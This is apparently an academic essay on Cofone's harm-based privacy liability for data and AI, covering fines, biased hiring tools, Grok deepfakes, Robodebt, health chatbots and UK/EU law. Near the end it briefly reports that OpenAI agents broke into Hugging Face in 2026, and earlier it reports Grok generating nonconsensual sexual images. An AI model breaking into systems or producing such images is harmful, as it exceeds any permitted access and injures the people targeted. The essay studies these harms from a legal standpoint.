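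### Fines and damages in the Grindr case

Cofone's dual regime would combine private claims for compensation with enforcement by a public regulator. Pasquale illustrates it with a €9.6 million fine against Grindr, but that figure was a proposal. In December 2021 Norway's data protection authority imposed a final fine of 65 million kroner, about €6.5 million, after receiving new information about Grindr's finances and considering changes the company had made. Norway's privacy appeals board and the Oslo District Court later upheld the fine.

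Grindr's users received nothing from the fine. In 2024 a law firm filed a separate claim in London for hundreds of users, alleging that Grindr had shared their HIV status with other companies. Under the dual regime, such claims would be a normal part of enforcement, and users wouldn't have to wait for a regulator to act. In Canada, by contrast, people suing under the main federal privacy statute must first complain to the privacy commissioner, wait for a report, and then start a new case in court. US federal health privacy law provides only for fines.

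Pasquale asks how courts and regulators should divide this work. He assumes that Cofone would let regulators keep the fines they collect, at least up to a point, to pay for future investigations. He also worries that court orders that make companies change their practices could duplicate a regulator's rules, or require more or less than those rules do. He would have courts consult the rules before issuing such orders, and regulators reconsider the rules whenever a court requires more.

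Cofone replied that agencies could penalise systemic practices, such as a biased algorithm, while the people it harmed sought compensation. This gives fines and compensation separate purposes but leaves open what should happen when a company has to pay both for the same conduct. In the $10 million illustration, if a class action were certain to succeed and a fine for the full harm were also certain, the company would pay $20 million. Regulators could reduce a fine to allow for damages, but they often decide years before the courts do.

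### Courts, politics and power

In *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, Bietti (2024) doubts that lawsuits are the right remedy for surveillance. She expects slow, expensive litigation to leave the most vulnerable and least legally savvy victims with nothing. Class actions that include people automatically weaken this objection, since victims don't have to find a lawyer or even know about the harm, but they don't remove it. Cofone grants that it can be hard to say who is liable for what when a hiring algorithm gradually narrows a group's opportunities without ever rejecting an obviously qualified person. He therefore accepts that rules applying before harm occurs are essential in such areas.

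Bietti's deeper objection is that Google could pay compensation and keep tracking people. She considers deterrence the best reply, because a company that has to pay often enough may stop. Whether it stops depends heavily on the chance of liability. When that chance is 30%, the company in the earlier example treats damages as a business expense, and Bietti's criticism is correct. A ban doesn't depend on a court's estimate of the harm, but it also needs effective enforcement, and legislators have to know beforehand what to ban.

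Bietti would prefer a well-funded expert agency to interpret broad standards, since judges lack technical expertise and may not be able to find out what happens inside companies. Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Taking Power Seriously*, argues that expertise can't settle these questions, whoever decides them. American politicians of both parties can support procedural privacy reforms, but they disagree once they have to decide whether children need privacy from their parents or whether to ban facial recognition. Judges who apply "privacy's social value" would also have to take sides.

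Cofone agrees that such decisions are political, and hopes to ground them in privacy's role as a foundation for autonomy, democracy, intimacy and equality. Those values may give judges a common vocabulary, but they won't settle many of the disputes. If autonomy includes safety from abuse, a parent who reads a teenager's messages and a teenager who objects can both appeal to values on that list.

Kaminski supports more liability but argues that who interprets a law may matter as much as its content. She says the GDPR's procedural rules have real force partly because the EU's Court of Justice reads them in light of a charter of fundamental rights. The cases on stored inferences support her argument. The Court of Justice was willing to consider compensation in the Austrian postal case, while the US Supreme Court turned away people in much the same position in *TransUnion*. The courts were applying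 different laws, but they also disagree about what counts as an injury. If American federal courts applied Cofone's standard, they might well interpret it narrowly. He has suggested relying on state courts, which could make liability work even if federal courts still refused to hear most claims.

### Deterring useful practices

Liability could also deter practices that do more good than harm. Suppose the practice in the illustration also gave users $8 million of benefits they didn't pay for. Its total benefits would be $12 million against $10 million of harm, but a company that earned $4 million from it and was certain to owe $10 million would still give it up. Charging users might solve the problem, but not if the benefits went to people who weren't customers, such as patients who gain from medical research.

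Cofone requires that a privacy loss be unjustified, which protects useful practices only if judges recognise their benefits. Companies can't be sure in advance that judges will. *Beyond Data Ownership* presents strict liability as more predictable than negligence, under which companies may overspend on precautions because they don't know how much care a court will expect. But under Cofone's later definition of harm, companies would instead be unsure which practices a court would call exploitation.

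Miller's *The Role of Institutions and Policy in Balancing Privacy and Information* proposes a narrower version of liability. Miller does not want privacy policy to discourage data collection for online advertising, but would expand companies' liability for practices that expose a user to "specific and significant harm" or the risk of it. This threshold would spare companies many doubtful claims, but it would probably also exclude a loss of $5 per person. If so, the company in the original example could keep earning $4 million by doing $10 million of harm.

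## What the proposal asks of AI developers and deployers

### From the careful driver to the hiring tool

In the May 2025 essay *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, Cofone argued that accountability for AI should cover the consequences of both developing and deploying a model. A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses it on or for people.

Cofone thinks AI needs the kind of judgement in hindsight that courts use in traffic cases. If a driver keeps to the speed limit on an icy road and hits a cyclist, a court can still find that a reasonable driver would have slowed down. The court applies this general standard of care after the crash, when it knows what the road was like.

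The analogy to car accidents is less helpful for deciding who should pay. A driver controls the car when it crashes, but an AI system may cause harm because of choices that two companies made years apart. The deployer roughly corresponds to the driver and the developer to the carmaker, whose liability for defective cars comes from a different part of the law than the driver's. AI harms can also be harder to notice than car accidents, since a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her.

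In his 2025 replies, Cofone accepted that liability is hard to assign when a hiring system gradually narrows a group's opportunities. In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, 1,000 women and 1,000 men with similar qualifications apply to an employer each year, and the employer interviews 100 of each. It then buys a screening tool trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men. A few years later, it interviews 90 women and 110 men.

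Ten women a year lose an interview, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 910 women turned away has only about a 1% chance of being one of them, and civil courts normally ask whether the defendant probably caused the loss. The employer may not notice a problem, because a gap of 20 interviews would arise by chance about one year in seven. The developer can compare results across its customers, and if ten of them had the same gap, chance would almost certainly not explain it.

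Every applicant loses some privacy when the tool predicts how well they would do the job, but it is the women who suffer privacy harm. Cofone considers it an attack on dignity and autonomy when a biased system uses people's gender or race against them, even if nobody loses money. The lost interviews and wages are consequential harm. If an interview was worth $5,000 on average, the women together lost $50,000 a year, or about $55 for each woman turned away.

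Both companies could dispute the privacy claim because a tool that underrates women gives the employer partly false beliefs about them, which Cofone and Robertson treated in 2018 as damage to reputation. The employer could add that it bought the tool to save time and exploited nobody. The women would have to argue that profiting from the scores without checking their effects counts as exploitation.

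Cofone doesn't set out how a court should divide liability between the two companies, but his argument about incentives suggests that each should pay for the risks it could have reduced. The developer chose the training data and could have tested the tool on men and women separately, while the employer chose the cut-off score and could have monitored who passed. Joint liability would let the women claim the full amount from either company and leave the companies to divide the bill. Applicants wouldn't have to prove which company did what, but a small employer could have to pay for a bankrupt developer's mistakes. American discrimination law has already begun to reach developers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could sue a software company as the agent of the employers that used its screening tools.

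The women would need the developer's training data and test results, the employer's scores and interview records, and each applicant's gender, which perhaps neither company recorded.

### Breach of a general duty as a trigger

Cofone's replies offer a way to simplify such a case. A breach of data minimisation or privacy by design (building safeguards into a system from the start) could trigger liability when regulators couldn't have anticipated a harm but a court can verify it afterwards.

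Suppose a hiring tool used applicants' hobbies and postcodes as well as their qualifications. A court could ask whether the tool needed the extra data. If it didn't, and the data contributed to lower scores for women, the developer would be liable even though no law specifically banned the use of hobbies in hiring software. An employer that supplied the extra data without good reason could also be liable.

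This trigger would miss some biased systems. Cofone points to credit scoring, where systems disproportionately deny loans to minority applicants even without data on race, because they draw inferences from zip codes and purchases. A lender can argue that someone's spending is relevant to whether they will repay a loan. Data minimisation can also make bias harder to find, since testing a tool for bias against women usually requires knowing which applicants are women. To allow such testing, Cofone would have to count the data it requires as necessary.

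The trigger is also in some tension with the proposal's central claim, because a company that breaches data minimisation hasn't followed every rule. The GDPR already imposes both duties and allows compensation for damage caused by a breach, so the trigger would change little in Europe. It would change more in the United States, which has no comparable federal law for companies in general.

### The writings of 2026

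Cofone's more recent work is mostly about limits that apply before anyone suffers harm. His Just Security article *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* discusses Grok, a chatbot on the social network X that generated sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent.

Cofone argues that the usual approach to illegal content, removing it and punishing the user who made it, fails when the platform's own model makes the images, because the model can produce more as fast as moderators remove them. X blocked certain prompts only in some countries, so someone elsewhere could still create an image of a woman in Britain that could circulate there within minutes. Cofone wants X to block these prompts worldwide.

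Cofone suggests that regulators could treat such a capability as a product defect. Developers often reply that a capability is "dual-use", meaning it has legitimate as well as harmful uses. Cofone considers this a poor defence when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. A court deciding a negligence claim would ask much the same questions, so his test could support compensation too. The test works best for sexual images of real people, which hardly anyone defends. It is harder to apply to models that can write malware, which he also mentions, because code that tests a company's defences may look much like code that attacks them, and a control meant to block attacks could easily block the tests too.

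Controls on the AI model would also avoid a difficulty with Cofone's definition of privacy loss. A fake nude image gives viewers no true information about the woman it depicts. Under the 2018 privacy model, she would have lost reputation but not privacy, even though the image plainly wrongs her.

Cofone's white paper *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (2026) responds to a review of Canada's Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions. The review proposed mandatory privacy assessments for programmes that use personal data "to make a decision about someone". Cofone would extend them to any AI system that processes personal information at scale or could affect some groups more than others.

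Cofone's main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax and welfare records to find people the government had supposedly overpaid. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. The government sent incorrect debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, and Cofone links these notices to fear, distress and sometimes self-harm and death. He puts the settlement at about A$1.8 billion, including A$746 million in refunds. A Royal Commission found that designers could have detected the errors before the scheme began.

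Cofone claims that the review's wording would have missed Robodebt because the scheme never made a decision about someone at any single moment. That is hard to accept, since each debt notice was a decision about somebody. But nobody could tell from a single notice that the same faulty calculation had produced so many others. His example of airport facial recognition is better, because the system scans every passenger but makes an identifiable decision only about those it flags.

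The white paper would require institutions to check, before deploying a system, whether its error rates differ between demographic groups. Institutions would also have to publish information that private contractors hold, such as design specifications, descriptions of training data and test results. A similar duty on companies would give the women in the hiring example much of the evidence they need. Cofone would let people demand an explanation of a score that strongly influences a decision, even if an official formally makes it. If a caseworker almost always accepts a benefit applicant's risk score, or a recruiter sees only the candidates a tool has ranked highest, the important choice has been made before either of them acts.

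Its later proposals add enforcement and compensation. Canada's privacy commissioner could order an institution to change or shut down an AI system, and institutions would face financial penalties. People could seek compensation in court after the commissioner found a violation, or go straight to court when an AI decision affected their constitutional rights to equality, liberty or security. Class actions would be available for harms spread across a group. The penalties may deter less than Cofone hopes, since a government department would pay them with public money. Compensation would depend on a breach of the Act, whereas under the approach in his book an organisation would sometimes have to pay despite full compliance.

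In July 2026, Cofone wrote in Policy Options about Canada's Bill C-36. The bill would give a new regulator power over surveillance pricing, in which a company charges someone more after working out how much they will pay. Cofone objects that a company can predict what a customer will pay from the behaviour of similar people, so a rule about the customer's own information wouldn't cover the practice. His objection depends on how the bill defines personal information, because a prediction about an identifiable customer is arguably information about her, wherever the company got the underlying data.

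Cofone also wants the law to restrict what companies do with their inferences, and this objection to the bill is harder to answer. Under the bill, a lender would have to tell applicants that an automated system decided their loan, and applicants could ask which data it used, but this duty doesn't limit what the system may decide. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act might have set binding minimum rules, but it died when the parliamentary session ended in 2025, and the government's new strategy doesn't propose a replacement.

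These positions are consistent with the 2025 replies, in which Cofone already combined bans and audits with liability, but the emphasis has changed. The articles on Grok and Bill C-36 mainly call for limits set in advance, and none of the three writings develops the book's most distinctive idea, that companies can be liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. This may be because Cofone was responding to a scandal, a government consultation and a bill.

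### Health chatbots in clinics and at home

How much harm-based liability would add depends partly on what the deployer already owes people. *Asking the Right Questions* (Haupt, 2024) compares doctors who use AI chatbots with consumers who ask them for health advice directly. A doctor uses professional judgement to assess the chatbot's answer and owes the patient loyalty and confidentiality. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, also applies to chatbots designed for medical use. A consumer who asks a chatbot directly usually lacks these protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* adds that medical records largely lose HIPAA's protection once someone uploads them to a consumer AI tool.

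Haupt cites a 2019 study of 36 leading apps for depression and quitting smoking, which found that 29 sent data to Facebook or Google services but only 12 disclosed this in their privacy policies. A regulator concerned with consent would ask the others to disclose it. Haupt follows Cofone in asking what the companies did with the data and whom it harmed. She thinks this approach would also improve protection in clinics, because HIPAA lets organisations use health data once they have removed identifying details, even though others can often work out whose data it is.

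Liability is simpler in one respect when people use a chatbot at home, because the company that built it often also offers it to the public. In a hospital, a court might have to consider the developer, the hospital and the doctor. Haupt and Cofone both see promise in making technology companies information fiduciaries, which would have to act in the interests of people who trust them with data. But a woman who tells a chatbot about her brother's addiction also exposes him, though he never trusted the company with his data. A duty owed only to users would not protect him, but liability for harm could.

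### What British and European law already covers

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how existing English law applies to unintended AI harm. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing. The taskforce concluded that courts can mostly manage without a new liability regime. Contracts would usually divide the risk between companies, and people without a contract would mainly claim in negligence.

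According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement says that the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty of care to the people the tool affects if the developer should have known that harmful errors were likely and hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses it couldn't foresee. The taskforce thinks a developer could be liable for releasing a dangerous model without suitable safeguards, but only in rare cases. Cofone's argument about Grok would make such liability less rare.

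Some parts of the proposal would help when both a developer and a deployer may be responsible for a harm. A hospital trust, for example, could be liable to a patient for a faulty diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Courts could also draw inferences against a company whose failure to keep records made causation harder to prove.

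The women in the hiring example would gain less from this, because English negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial loss. They would do better to sue the employer under equality law, which covers unjustified practices that disadvantage women. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement excludes data protection and public authorities' use of AI, so it doesn't address most of Cofone's subject or a British equivalent of Robodebt.

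In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

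The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) remains in force and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the same date as the deadline for national legislation. The directive treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects without proof of fault. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly liable.

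All of these rules would help applicants suing over a hiring tool, but the directive doesn't cover their losses. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble states that privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who developed depression after Grok generated a sexual image of her might have a claim if a court accepted that the missing safeguards were a defect. Other victims would still have to rely on the GDPR or discrimination law. A legislator who accepted Cofone's account of harm could borrow the directive's rules on evidence and joint liability, since Cofone offers few of his own.

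### Training data and concrete harm

Canadian privacy regulators found in 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by training ChatGPT on publicly accessible web data without adequate consent. In *Canada’s Privacy Ruling on AI Training Data Sets a Bad Precedent*, Castro (2026) objected on behalf of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. He argues that no company could get consent from the billions of people whose posts appear in training data. He wants regulators to ask whether training materially increases the risk of concrete harm, given that search engines already index the same pages.

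Like Castro, Cofone thinks consent works badly at this scale and wants the law to look at outcomes, but they differ over which outcomes count. Cofone's 2025 essay mentions that language models can learn from online forums to predict mental health traits or political views from how people write. An insurer could use such a model to infer from a woman's posts about football that she may be depressed, whereas a search engine could find the posts but normally couldn't make that inference. Castro's test would probably require further damage, such as a higher premium, while Cofone could count the insurer's exploitative use of the inference as a harm even if her premium stayed the same.

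Cofone and Castro may disagree less about training itself. Unless a model repeats someone's personal details, it is hard to say what anyone has learned about her until a company uses the model to draw a conclusion about her. Most training may therefore fall outside Cofone's definition of privacy loss, which is close to what Castro wants.

### AI harms outside the proposal

For Cofone, privacy harm always involves exploiting people's information, so his liability proposal leaves out many AI harms. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can injure someone without exploiting her data, and Haupt treats bad medical advice as a separate problem. A self-driving car can likewise hit a pedestrian without exploiting his data. Workers who lose their jobs to automation wouldn't have a claim either.

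The same limit applies to cyberattacks by AI agents. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Even if the agents had copied personal data, the people affected would have trouble showing that OpenAI exploited it for gain, and the theory would not cover Hugging Face's own costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Cofone's Grok article covers some of these dangers, including malware and instructions for making dangerous substances, but it treats them as product defects, which don't require a privacy harm.
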